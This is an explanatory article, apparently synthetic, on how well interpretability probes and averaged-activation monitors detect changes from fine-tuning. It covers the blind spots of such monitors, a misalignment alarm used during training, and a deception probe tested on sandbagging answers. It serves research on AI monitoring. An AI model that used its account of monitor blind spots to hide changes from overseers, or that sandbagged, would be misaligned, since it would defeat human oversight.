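# How well interpretability probes detect distributed changes in neural network representations

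## Activations, probes and the ways fine-tuning can change them

Fine-tuning takes an already trained neural network, the base model, and trains it further on a smaller and more specific dataset. This changes both how the network behaves and the numbers it computes internally. The most common of several tools for reading those numbers is the probe, a small classifier that uses them to predict something about the text, such as whether a request is harmful. Google runs probes in user-facing versions of its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyber-attacks, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that informed them.

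A probe is trained on the activations of one network, but deployed networks change. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes how developers compress a model to serve it more cheaply, fine-tune it or attach small add-on weights, while leaving the probe unchanged. Reusing a probe saves developers from collecting labelled prompts, extracting activations and fitting a new probe for every new model, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) points out. People therefore check fine-tuned models with probes trained on the base model, and whether those probes still work depends on how fine-tuning changes the activations.

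### The activation table

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, researchers usually take activations from the residual stream, the running sum of layer outputs that the model passes from layer to layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Tsatsos examines, each of these lists has 4,096 entries. Each position in the list is called a unit (or neuron, in older work).

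Running a fixed set of inputs through a network and stacking the activations from one layer gives a table with one row per input and one column per unit. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's representation at a layer as this table. A prompt has many tokens, so researchers have to choose how to represent it in a single row. Duan uses the last token's activation, and Tsatsos uses the average over the last eight tokens.

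A toy network with two units and four inputs is enough to show most of what can happen.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A (harmless) | 1 | 1 |
| B (harmless) | 1 | 3 |
| C (harmful) | 5 | 1 |
| D (harmful) | 5 | 3 |

Fine-tuning changes the values in the table of activations, but for the same inputs it usually leaves the number of rows and columns unchanged. Subtracting one table from the other would make little sense for two unrelated networks because, as *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (2023) notes, the order of the units is often arbitrary. A fine-tuned network starts from its base model's weights, so each unit initially corresponds to the same unit in the base model, but how much of that correspondence survives training has to be measured.

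### Kinds of fine-tuning

A base model does little more than continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a base model is asked to complete a sentence about the American president in 2006. The model gives the right name, then continues with fragments of web pages, while a fine-tuned model of the same size answers in two sentences and stops. Three training methods produced most of the fine-tuned models used in later comparisons.

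Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. It uses the same next-token prediction objective as before, except that developers mask out the prompt so the model learns to produce answers rather than questions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a saved reference model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026) describes how the algorithm samples a group of answers to each question, rewards each one, and scores each answer by comparing its reward with the others in the group. A penalty term keeps the model near a reference version of itself.

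*LoRA* (2021) introduced a method that limits which weights training changes. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only small matrices added to each layer. Each addition is low-rank, meaning it is the product of two thin matrices. For a square weight matrix 4,096 wide, an addition of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, while the full matrix has about 16.8 million. A developer can combine LoRA with any of the three methods above. Training fewer weights does not necessarily mean a small change in the activation table, because each addition acts on every input that passes through its layer.

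### Ways of reading the table

Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) gives the standard definition of a probe as a classifier that predicts some property from a network's intermediate representations and is trained separately from the network. Most probes for language models are linear. Their score is a weighted sum of the units plus an offset, *w·x + b*, and a positive score means the probe predicts that the property is present. In the toy table, "unit 1 minus 3" is a perfect linear probe for harmfulness. It gives A and B a score of −2 and C and D a score of 2, and it does not use unit 2. A frozen probe is trained on the base model and applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model, while a retrained probe is trained from scratch on the fine-tuned model's activations. Success is usually measured by AUC, the probability that a randomly picked positive example scores above a randomly picked negative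 one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

A difference of means is simpler still. It is the average of one group's rows minus the average of another's. The harmful mean minus the harmless mean is (5, 2) − (1, 2) = (4, 0), a vector that points along unit 1. Researchers use this vector as a direction, or project activations onto it to get a score.

A similarity measure takes two whole tables for the same inputs and returns one number for how alike they are. Some measures first line up the units of one table with those of the other, while others compare which inputs lie close together in each. Other tools are finer-grained. Sparse autoencoders, for example, rewrite each activation as a few active features from a learned dictionary.

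### Five changes

We can plot each row of the toy table as a point on graph paper. Fine-tuning moves the points, and the columns below show five ways it might move them.

| Input | Before | Common shift | Cancelling shifts | Stretch | Rotation | Rearrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmless) | (1, 1) | (4, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| B (harmless) | (1, 3) | (4, 3) | (0, 3) | (2, 6) | (−3, 1) | (5, 3) |
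| C (harmful) | (5, 1) | (8, 1) | (6, 1) | (10, 2) | (−1, 5) | (5, 1) |
| D (harmful) | (5, 3) | (8, 3) | (4, 3) | (10, 6) | (−3, 5) | (1, 3) |

A common shift adds the same vector to every row, here 3 on unit 1. The points keep their positions relative to one another, so A and B are still 2 apart, and A and C are still 4 apart. Some comparisons deliberately remove this kind of change. For example, *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) assumes that each column's average has already been subtracted, which removes any common shift.

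Shifts can also differ from input to input and cancel on average. If A and C gain 1 on unit 1 while B and D lose 1, each point moves by 1, but the column averages stay at 3 and 2. Distances between points can still change. The distance between A and D, for example, falls from about 4.5 to about 2.8.

A stretch multiplies the values of some or all units. Doubling every value doubles all distances but leaves the angles between points, measured from zero, unchanged. An uneven stretch can also change which points are closest. Multiplying only unit 2 by 3 puts A and B 6 apart but leaves A and C 4 apart, so A's nearest neighbour changes from B to C. Klabunde and colleagues note more generally that linear maps of this less restricted kind need not preserve distances or angles.

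Rotation preserves both. In the example, the sheet makes a quarter turn and the four points keep their arrangement. The contrast between harmful and harmless used to lie along unit 1 and now lies along unit 2, so the difference of means has gone from (4, 0) to (0, 4). Tsatsos measures rotation as the angle between the difference of means in the base model and in its successor. In the example, this angle is 90 degrees. With thousands of units, a direction can turn by a smaller angle and spread over many units at once.

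In the last column, B and D swap positions. A's nearest neighbour was B, another harmless request, and is now D, a harmful one. This is a case of cancelling shifts, since B moves by +4 on unit 1 and D by −4, but it deserves its own name because it changes which inputs are near each other and because no single shift, stretch or rotation of the whole sheet could produce it. When the inputs have labels, one can also look for a rearrangement among groups. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) group the inputs into one cluster per label, measure the distance between every pair of clusters (ten distances for five labels), and correlate the distances before fine-tuning with those after. A high correlation means that the labels have kept their relative positions, even if they have changed in other ways.

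Actual fine-tuning is free to mix all five.

### Three averages

Many diagnostics shrink the table before they compare anything, and "the average activation" can refer to three different operations.

Averaging over tokens happens before the table exists, when someone turns a long prompt into a single row or a single score. The basic probe in Kramár and colleagues scores each token and takes the mean:

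score = (1/*n*) × (*w·x*₁ + *w·x*₂ + … + *w·x*ₙ)

Averaging token scores discards where in the prompt the signal was and how concentrated it was. If ten tokens score 5 each and all others score 0, the mean is 2.5 in a 20-token prompt but 0.05 in a 1,000-token prompt. To avoid this dilution, Kramár and colleagues also build probes that use the highest token score instead of the mean.

Averaging over inputs reduces the table to one vector with an entry per unit, which is (3, 2) for the toy table before fine-tuning. This discards the spread of the points and which input produced each one, so the vector is still (3, 2) after either the cancelling shifts or the rearrangement. A difference of means averages within each of two groups separately, so it keeps the difference between the group averages but loses the variation within each group.

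Averaging over units, the columns, leaves one number per input. Input B, at (1, 3), has an average of 2, and it would have the same average if fine-tuning moved it to (3, 1). Averaging loses direction, and in a model like Llama-3.1-8B it reduces 4,096 numbers per input to one.

The result also depends on whether averaging comes before or after comparison. Under the cancelling shifts, averaging the rows and then comparing the averages gives a difference of 0, while comparing row by row and then averaging the distances gives 1. The term "averaged diagnostic" covers only measures that average before comparing.

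### Three questions

Whether anything has changed, whether the information is still present, and whether an old probe still works are easily confused questions that need different tests. Comparing the two tables shows whether anything has changed. The usual test for whether the information is still present is to retrain a probe. Zhou and Srikumar, for instance, train new classifiers from scratch on both the original and the fine-tuned network. Testing whether an old probe still works requires keeping it frozen. Duan defines a frozen probe's deterioration as the change in its AUC between the base model and the updated one on the same held-out prompts.

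The rotation in the toy table changes the activations without removing the information, since a new probe that reads unit 2 would separate harmful from harmless inputs without error. But the frozen probe reads unit 1, where the harmful and harmless inputs now both have the values −1 and −3, so its AUC drops from 1 to 0.5. Duan calls this drift, as opposed to erasure, in which the signal is gone and retraining the probe would not recover it.

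Saying that a probe "works" can also mean two things, that it ranks inputs correctly or that it classifies them correctly at a fixed cut-off. After the common shift, the frozen probe still ranks both harmful inputs above both harmless ones, so its AUC is still 1. But all four inputs now exceed its cut-off of 3 on unit 1, so a filter using that cut-off would block all of them.

After the rearrangement, no straight line separates A and B from C and D, so a retrained linear probe fails along with the frozen one. The information is still there, since a slightly more complex rule, "harmful if exactly one of the two units is high", sorts all four inputs correctly. Belinkov observes that when a probe does badly, researchers tend to conclude either that the property is absent or that it is not there in a usable form, and those are different conclusions. No probe score can establish whether the network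 uses the information a probe extracts.

In each of these cases, a frozen probe keeps producing scores after the update, even if they no longer track harmfulness. To find out whether they still do, the probe's users need fresh activations from the updated model and labels to check the scores against.

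## What an average can and cannot detect

The cancelling shifts in the toy table move every point but leave the column averages unchanged. A short algebraic calculation gives the exact share of a change that an average misses, and a related theorem shows that linear probes have the same limit.

### Splitting the change in two

Let Δ be the change in one input's activation, meaning its row after fine-tuning minus its row before. Its squared length, |Δ|², is the sum of the squares of its entries. Call the average change over all inputs *m*. Each input's Δ is then *m* plus a remainder *r*, and the remainders average to zero. Squaring gives

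|Δ|² = |*m*|² + 2 *m·r* + |*r*|²

Averaging over the inputs removes the middle term, because *m* is the same for every input and *r* averages to zero. That leaves

mean of |Δ|² = |mean Δ|² + total variance of Δ

where the total variance is each unit's variance across inputs, summed over the units. Comparing the average activation before and after fine-tuning reveals *m* and nothing else, so it detects only the first term. Applied to the five changes in the toy table, the split comes out as follows.

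| Change | Average squared movement | Part an average detects | Part it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common shift | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Cancelling shifts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stretch (doubling) | 18 | 13 | 5 |
| Rotation | 36 | 26 | 10 |
| Rearrangement | 8 | 0 | 8 |

The stretch and the rotation move the average only because the four points lie around (3, 2), not around zero. If fine-tuning had stretched or rotated the points about their own centre, the average would not have moved.

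Changes cancel completely when half the inputs move by some vector δ and the other half by −δ. The mean change is then zero although every input has moved by |δ|, so the whole change is in the variance term, however large δ is. Partial cancellation can also hide most of a change. If 60% of inputs move by δ and 40% by −δ, the average moves by 0.2δ, which accounts for 4% of the mean squared movement. With a 75–25 split, that share is 25%.

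Averaging is good at detecting a weak shift that many inputs share. In a random sample of *n* inputs, the remainders left after subtracting this shift do not cancel perfectly, but the expected squared length of their average is only their total variance divided by *n*. A shift whose squared length is a thousandth of that variance would be lost on any single input, but with 10,000 inputs its squared length is ten times that of the noise in the average.

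Whether an average detects a change also depends on which inputs it includes. Suppose fine-tuning moves the harmful inputs C and D by +1 on unit 1 and the harmless inputs A and B by −1. The overall average stays at (3, 2), but the difference of means grows from (4, 0) to (6, 0). Grouping by harmfulness does not reveal the original cancelling shifts, because one input in each group goes up and the other goes down.

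### The same limit for linear classifiers

A trained classifier might seem more sensitive than a subtraction of averages because it can weigh thousands of units together. One way to test this is to stack the two activation tables, label each row "base" or "fine-tuned", and train a linear probe to predict the label.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear predictor beats the best constant predictor, for any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. A constant predictor ignores the activation and gives every row the same score. A loss is a penalty for bad predictions, which training minimises. It is convex if the loss at an average of several scores is never more than the average of their losses. The logistic loss used to train most probes is convex, so the theorem covers it.

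One direction of the proof uses the convexity of the loss. The average loss over the rows of one class is at least the loss at their average score, which for a linear predictor is the score of the average row. So if both classes have the same average row, a constant predictor that gives every row that score does at least as well as the linear predictor.

Conversely, if the class means differ, a probe can beat a constant guess. This is easiest to see with a logistic probe and equal numbers of rows from the two networks. When all its weights are zero, the probe makes the constant guess, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a quarter of the difference between the class means. A small step along that difference therefore lowers the loss.

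If the classes are "base" and "fine-tuned", the difference between their means is the mean of Δ. The probe can therefore learn to distinguish them exactly when the first term of the decomposition is not zero. The theorem also explains why a retrained probe for harmfulness fails after the rearrangement, which gives the harmless and harmful inputs the same mean, (3, 2).

The guarantee does not cover accuracy or AUC, because neither is a convex loss. Suppose a unit reads 0 for four inputs in the base model and 1, 1, 1 and −3 for the same inputs after fine-tuning. Both means are 0, yet a cut-off at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight rows correctly, and the unit's AUC is 0.75. Training a logistic probe on these rows would not find that cut-off, because its loss is lowest when the weight is zero. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that some linear scores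 can still be informative under AUC when the means are equal, but an optimally fitted logistic probe gives every row the same score and so has an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit it.

They also warn that means that are equal in one dataset may differ in another. The averages of two finite samples almost always differ slightly. With 4,096 units, a linear probe can usually separate 2,000 training rows without error even if both sets came from the same distribution, so only its performance on held-out inputs is evidence of a change.

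Equal means overall can hide unequal means within subgroups. In a test on chest X-rays, He and colleagues used the method from *LEACE* to edit the image representations so that their average was the same for patients with and without a chest tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a tube could still be detected from the edited representations. The equivalent check for fine-tuning is to compare the two networks one topic at a time, because changes that cancel out when averaged over all topics may not cancel out within a single topic.

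### Equal means, different covariances

Some changes leave the average activation the same even though the activations before and after the change are perfectly distinguishable. Suppose two inputs have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) in the base model, and fine-tuning flips the sign of unit 2, giving (1, −1) and (−1, 1). This is the ±δ case again, with δ = (0, 2), so the average stays at (0, 0).

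Both networks have a mean of (0, 0), and each unit takes the values 1 and −1 before and after fine-tuning, so comparing the means or checking the units one by one finds no difference. Fine-tuning changes how the units vary together. Their covariance is +1 in the base model, where they rise and fall together, and −1 in the fine-tuned model, where one rises when the other falls. Multiplying the two coordinates separates the models perfectly, giving +1 for every base row and −1 for every fine-tuned row.

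A quadratic classifier can use this product. Its score has a weight for each unit, for the square of each unit, and for the product of each pair of units. This makes it a linear classifier on a longer list of numbers, so the equal-means theorem applies to that list. Under a convex loss, a quadratic classifier beats a constant score exactly when the two networks differ in their means or covariances.

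Comparing means and pairwise covariances can miss changes that involve three or more units together. For example, suppose three units each have a value of 1 or −1, and their product is always +1 in base rows and −1 in fine-tuned rows. If all combinations that fit this rule are equally common, the means and pairwise covariances are identical in both sets, and a classifier must multiply all three values together to find the difference.

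A general two-sample test doesn't require a list of products chosen in advance. It checks whether two sets of rows could have come from the same distribution. One version, the energy distance, is twice the average distance between rows from different sets, minus the average distance within each set. It is zero only when the distributions match. In the two-unit example, rows from different networks are always 2 apart, while two rows drawn at random from the same network are 1.41 apart on average (0 if they are the same point, 2.83 otherwise). The energy distance is therefore 4 − 2.83, or about 1.17. With enough rows, randomly shuffling the labels shows that chance rarely produces a value this large.

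Even a perfect two-sample test would miss the rearrangement in the toy table, because swapping B and D leaves the same four points on the graph paper. Detecting the change requires tracking which input produced which row. The decomposition does this by computing Δ for each input, and similarity measures such as RSA do it by comparing the distances between particular inputs.

### The cost in data

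A linear classifier for a layer of 4,096 units has 4,097 numbers to fit, including the offset. A quadratic classifier has about 8.4 million more, one for each unit's square and each product of two units. The standard way to fit it is to estimate the covariance matrix of each class and invert it, but 1,000 inputs can show variation in at most 999 directions. The other 3,097 appear to have no variance, so the matrix has no inverse. A common remedy is to keep only the 50 or so directions with the most variance, which cuts the number of squares and products to 1,275. The classifier then can't detect a change outside those directions.

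Distance-based tests avoid fitting millions of weights, but they dilute small changes. Suppose the sign flip affects two units out of 4,096 and the rest are unrelated noise with a variance of 1. The average squared distance between two rows is then 8,192, and the two affected units contribute only 4 of it.

Testing each pair of units separately works better if the change is concentrated in a few pairs. Among 8.4 million pairs, a 5% significance threshold would produce about 420,000 false positives, so a far stricter threshold is needed. With 1,000 inputs per network and roughly bell-shaped activations, a single pair's correlation would have to change by about 0.26 to be detected. This test would easily detect the sign flip, which changes the correlation from +1 to −1, but it would miss a change of 0.05 in each of thousands of correlations, even though that change may involve far more of the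 network.

A test's name is a poor guide to whether it detects more than differences in means. Hotelling's test, the classic multivariate comparison of two groups, compares only their means and uses the covariances to scale the difference, so it misses the ±δ case. Gilron, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2017) note in *What's in a pattern?* that it is also weak at detecting differences in means when there are about as many dimensions as samples. They used a variant designed for more dimensions than samples, which also compares only means.

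### Regional averages and voxel patterns

Neuroscientists had a similar argument about functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures blood-oxygen changes in small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, as a stand-in for neural activity. The conventional analysis averages the voxels in a region, or smooths the image, and tests whether the region is more active in one condition than in another. Kriegeskorte and Bandettini (2007) objected in *Analyzing for information, not activation, to exploit high-resolution fMRI* that averaging and smoothing remove the fine-grained patterns that high-resolution scanners had made available.

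A toy simulation compares two experimental conditions in a region of 113 voxels. The regional average hardly differs between the conditions, and no single voxel differs significantly, but a multivariate test on all the voxels together finds a significant difference (p < 0.05).

Pooling weak evidence across voxels can reveal a change that the regional average and single-voxel tests both miss. Suppose a region has 113 voxels, and each voxel's response differs between conditions by about one standard error, upwards in half of them and downwards in the rest. The differences cancel in the regional average, and no voxel passes a test alone. But the sum of the squared differences, measured in standard errors, is about 226. With no real effect and independent voxels, it would be about 113, give or take 15. Kriegeskorte and Bandettini describe a simple brain map that uses this principle. It squares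 each voxel's test statistic before smoothing, because smoothing first would let opposite signs cancel.

The simulation is relevant to averaging over units, the columns of the activation table, but not to averaging over inputs. Its two conditions have different mean patterns, so a list of 113 voxel averages would preserve the whole effect. Information is lost only when that list is reduced to one number. The simulation's multivariate test compares mean patterns, so it would detect nothing in the ±δ case. The brain-imaging result is a good reason not to average a neural network's 4,096 units into one score, but it does not show that a test on all 4,096 means will catch every change.

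### What a pattern result proves

Pattern analysis soon became standard, and many studies reported it alongside conventional results. When the pattern test detected an effect and the average did not, researchers often concluded that the region used a multidimensional code, in which different voxels carry different kinds of information. Davis, LaRocque and colleagues (2014) tested that inference with simulations in *What do differences between multi-voxel and univariate analysis mean?* and rejected it. In the simulations, pattern tests responded to variation in effect size across voxels, even when every voxel coded the same linear relationship.

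A brain region might track only an object's size, with some voxels responding strongly to size and others weakly. Large and small objects would then produce different patterns, and a pattern test would detect the difference even though the region carries only one variable. In the lecture slides *MVPA caveats*, Lustig recommends naming the supposed dimensions in advance and checking whether including both improves the classifier's accuracy.

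This caution applies fully to neural networks. Fine-tuning could add a different multiple of one fixed vector to each activation vector. Thousands of units would change by different amounts, but all the changes would lie along a single line. The changes in the ±δ case also lie along a single line, even though an average misses them completely. Whether an average misses a change is therefore separate from whether the change is multidimensional, and establishing the latter requires counting the directions in which Δ varies.

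### Losing the sign

A conventional study tests whether a voxel's response differs between conditions in the same direction across participants. A pattern study usually computes a classifier's accuracy for each participant and averages the accuracies, which don't show which condition produced the larger response. If half the participants respond more to condition 1 and half respond more to condition 2, the pattern analysis finds a strong effect that the conventional analysis misses because the opposite differences cancel out.

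Averaging decoding accuracies across people can mislead, as an example in Discover Magazine shows. Participants imagine apples and bananas, and some find apples easier to picture while others find bananas easier. Activity in a brain area that only tracks effort will then differ between the two fruits within each person, and averaging the accuracies makes the area appear to encode fruit. Averaging the signed differences instead would cancel the effect of effort.

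Gilron and colleagues compared signed and unsigned tests on scans of 20 people who listened to human voices and other sounds. The signed test found 1,376 significant locations and the unsigned test found 1,331, but only 658 appeared in both. The unsigned test missed more than half of the locations the signed test found, so the signed test was not simply stricter. Pooling a pattern that people share can reveal effects too weak to find in each person separately, much as averaging over inputs reveals a weak common shift.

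For networks, a fine-tuning run corresponds to a participant. Suppose five runs of one recipe rotate a direction one way and five rotate it the other way. An unsigned score is large for all ten runs, while the average of the signed changes is close to zero. Both results are correct, but only the signed average is evidence about whether the recipe has a consistent effect.

### Problems specific to the scanner

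Other difficulties in the brain-imaging debate arise because scans measure neurons indirectly, through blood flow, which blurs and displaces the signal. In the visual cortex, stripes of tissue 0.5 to 1 mm wide each respond mainly to one eye, but Kriegeskorte and Bandettini describe high-resolution scans in which stimulating either eye activated largely the same voxels. The stripes appeared only when the researchers subtracted one image from the other. Software can record the value of each unit in an artificial network directly, without this blur.

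Single voxels are also noisy, which was one of the main reasons for averaging them. But running the same input through the same network twice gives the same activations, apart from small numerical differences. A Δ well above rounding error is therefore a real difference between the two networks being compared, although another training run might have produced a different Δ.

Scanners also pick up things other than brain activity. *Deconstructing multivariate decoding for the study of brain function* (Hebart and Baker, 2017) describes a 2006 competition to predict people's impressions of film clips from their brain scans. Many of the voxels that the winning team's classifier relied on were in the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities, where the signal may have come from head movement and other bodily noise. A probe on a neural network can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the change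 being studied. If the base and fine-tuned models receive differently formatted prompts, for instance, the probe may separate them by the formatting.

Matching one brain to another is even harder, because nobody knows which voxel in one person's brain corresponds to which in another's at the scale of millimetres, or whether such a correspondence exists. Two separately trained networks pose the same problem, but a fine-tuned model starts with the same units as its base model.

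## Averaged activations tested on fine-tuned language models

Averaging activations keeps only the shift that all inputs share, so its usefulness depends on how much of the change from real fine-tuning is shared across inputs. The best evidence for averaging comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They could often use a model's average activations on text unrelated to the fine-tuning to work out what the model had learned.

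### The Activation Difference Lens

Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, requires the base model, the fine-tuned model and some ordinary text, but not the fine-tuning data. The researchers run 10,000 samples of web text through both models and record the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample. At each position, they subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and average the differences over the samples. This gives five vectors, each the mean change *m* at one position.

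The researchers use a tool called Patchscope to turn a vector into words. It gives the model a prompt of repeated words, such as "hello → hello", that ends in a question mark. They overwrite the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the average difference, then look at which tokens the model predicts next. For a Gemma model trained on false advice about baking cakes, the top tokens included "Culinary" and "masterful". For a Qwen model trained to love cats, they included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

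The researchers also steered the fine-tuned model by adding a scaled copy of the vector to every token's activation as the model wrote. They made the copy as large as they could while keeping the text coherent. They asked a steered model trained on risky financial advice for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and it wrote about high-growth stocks.

The tests covered 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or finance, which also makes models misbehave on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. Another six had trained on a guessing game with a secret word, and the last had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences alone. At the best position for each base model and type of training, an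 average of 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were related to the training topic.

To get an overall score, Minder and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-5 describe the fine-tuning from the tokens and steered texts. A second language model graded the description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant roughly the right topic and higher grades required specifics. Other agents could only prompt the base and fine-tuned models and read their answers.

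| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the average differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With the average differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Prompting only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The prompting agents did well on the guessing-game models, which talk openly about the game, but much worse on the others. These agents had no access to activations, so the comparison shows that the average contains information that 50 prompts often fail to bring out. It does not show how much of the whole change the average contains.

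### Why narrow training leaves a common shift

Every document in a cake dataset is about cakes. A model can lower its training loss by representing cakes all the time, and nothing in the dataset penalises it for doing so on other text. This would shift the model's activations in a similar way across all text, which is the kind of change an average detects best.

Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by undoing the change along the average difference. If *u* is a vector of length 1 in that direction and Δ is the change in one token's activation, the edit is

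edited activation = fine-tuned activation − (Δ·*u*) *u*

This edit restores the base model's value along *u* and changes nothing else. On the fine-tuning data, it raised the loss in all three models tested, so the direction had been helping there. On general web text, it lowered the loss in a Qwen and a Llama model, as expected if the shift were a form of overfitting. It raised the loss slightly in a Gemma model, but edits along control directions had a similar effect. Because the edit also removes any movement along *u* that varies from token to token, the experiment shows that the direction matters, but not that the constant part of the shift accounts for the whole effect.

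If the shift comes from uniform training data, mixing in varied data should weaken it. The researchers tested this by adding up to 80,000 samples of unrelated web text to 40,000 documents about a false fact. Adding 4,000 samples made the traces much weaker, and with 40,000 no agent averaged above grade 2. In the Llama model, the smallest addition reduced the traces to baseline, but it also made the fine-tuning less effective at instilling the false facts. This loss was much smaller in the Qwen and Gemma models. Fine-tuning can therefore still instill a false fact when the averaged activations no longer reveal it.

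One possible reason is that a model trained on mixed data learns to apply the shift only to text on the relevant topic. Suppose the activations move by δ on a fraction *q* of inputs and don't change on the rest. The average activation then moves by *q*δ, and the squared length of that movement is a fraction *q* of the mean squared movement. If 2% of web samples touch on the topic, the average over web text captures 2% of the squared change. Averaging over on-topic text would recover the shift, but someone looking for an unknown fine-tune doesn't know which topic to choose.

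The method finds even less after broader training. When Minder and colleagues compared three chat models with their versions before chat training, the decoded tokens and steered texts were generally no more revealing than the baselines. Adapting three vision-language models to biomedical, food and satellite images left faint traces, which sometimes let the agent name the domain. However, failing to decode an average shift is weaker evidence than finding no shift. Chat training might move every activation in a way that no single word obviously describes, and Patchscope would then return nothing useful. The researchers also lacked the chat models' real training data, so they judged relevance against a substitute.

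Narrow training can still be detectable alongside the broader changes from chat training. In a test with five false facts and two model families, the agent did about as well when the comparison covered both chat training and the narrow fine-tune as when it covered the fine-tune alone.

### Seven projections as an alarm during training

The Activation Difference Lens searches for an unknown topic after training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) instead uses averaged activations to watch for one known danger, emergent misalignment, during training. Developers can check for it by questioning each checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and grading the answers, but repeating this every few steps takes a lot of compute.

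The monitor uses seven directions, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find the direction for a trait, the researchers give the base model five system prompts that express it and five that oppose it, each paired with 30 questions. The direction *d* is the difference of means between the two groups, scaled to length 1. At every checkpoint they run 115 neutral prompts, average the activations at the last prompt token and compute

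trait drift = (checkpoint mean − base mean) · *d*

The quantity in brackets is the mean change *m*, so changes that average to zero over the 115 prompts leave all seven numbers at zero. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicts the rate of misaligned answers from the seven numbers. The alarm goes off if the predicted rate is above 6%.

Nghiem and colleagues fitted a monitor for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using LoRA runs on four datasets, and tested it on three others. Of 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The monitors missed four of these and wrongly flagged five of the 251 safe ones, with an AUC of 0.989. The first version of the paper reported an AUC of 0.990, with 2.2% of dangerous checkpoints missed and 2.9% of safe ones flagged.

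| What the monitor uses | Dangerous missed | Safe flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait drifts | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Size of drift along its main axis | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Length of the mean change | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Drift along an "evil" persona direction | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Seven principal components of the mean change | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Sparse autoencoder features of the mean change | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
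| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The choice of directions matters. With seven directions for unrelated concepts such as humour and formality, the monitors missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and with random directions they missed 43.9%. But the activation-based alternatives also start from averages, and the table includes no method that compares distances between individual inputs.

The low error rates also depend on using a random forest. A linear model (ridge regression) fitted to the same seven numbers missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. The 468 checkpoints come from only 36 training runs, so they are far from independent. Resampling whole runs gives a 95% interval of 0.4% to 3.6% for the share of dangerous checkpoints the random forest missed.

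Another experiment tested whether the monitors react to any fine-tuning. The researchers trained the models on the same questions about extreme sports, with either dangerous or harmless answers. Training on harmless answers moved the average activation 72% as far as training on dangerous ones in Llama, and 65% as far in Qwen. Yet the monitors flagged only 0.9% of safe checkpoints and missed 6.2% of dangerous ones. The profile of a shift across several chosen directions can therefore be good evidence of danger, even though the shift's size is not.

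That profile has to be learned from examples, and it doesn't always transfer to other models or training methods. Monitors fitted on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, though refitting on that model's own runs cut the miss rate to 16.4%. Monitors fitted on LoRA runs missed about 22% when training changed all the weights. If the starting model was already misaligned, even recalibration didn't produce a reliable alarm. The monitor also doesn't usually give advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it went off before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four.

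### Which tokens go into the average

Minder and colleagues read the first five tokens and found that later positions, up to the 128th, generally carried less information about the fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues read only the last token of each prompt. A small informal experiment with a deception probe shows that the choice of which tokens to read can matter a lot.

The experiment used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and did not fine-tune it. Linear probes were trained on 287 honest and deceptive role-playing responses, then tested on 912 answers to multiple-choice questions. The deceptive answers in the test were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. One probe used the average activation over the whole response, and another used the average over its last four tokens. Each answer was then replaced with a fixed sentence that kept the selected option but dropped the reasoning.

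| Tokens averaged | AUC, original answers | AUC, fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

On the original answers, the whole-response probe ranked most deceptive answers below honest ones, while the four-token probe did slightly better than chance. Rewriting the answers helped the whole-response probe and hurt the four-token probe, and the two changes differed by 0.400 (95% interval 0.350 to 0.448). This result comes from a single model, and it can't be attributed to format alone because the rewriting also removed the reasoning. It does show that "the probe's AUC on the average activation" is an incomplete description of a measurement. Fine-tuning often changes the length and layout of a model's responses, which can shift the average if each model writes its own text, so the original and fine-tuned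 models should be run on the same tokens.

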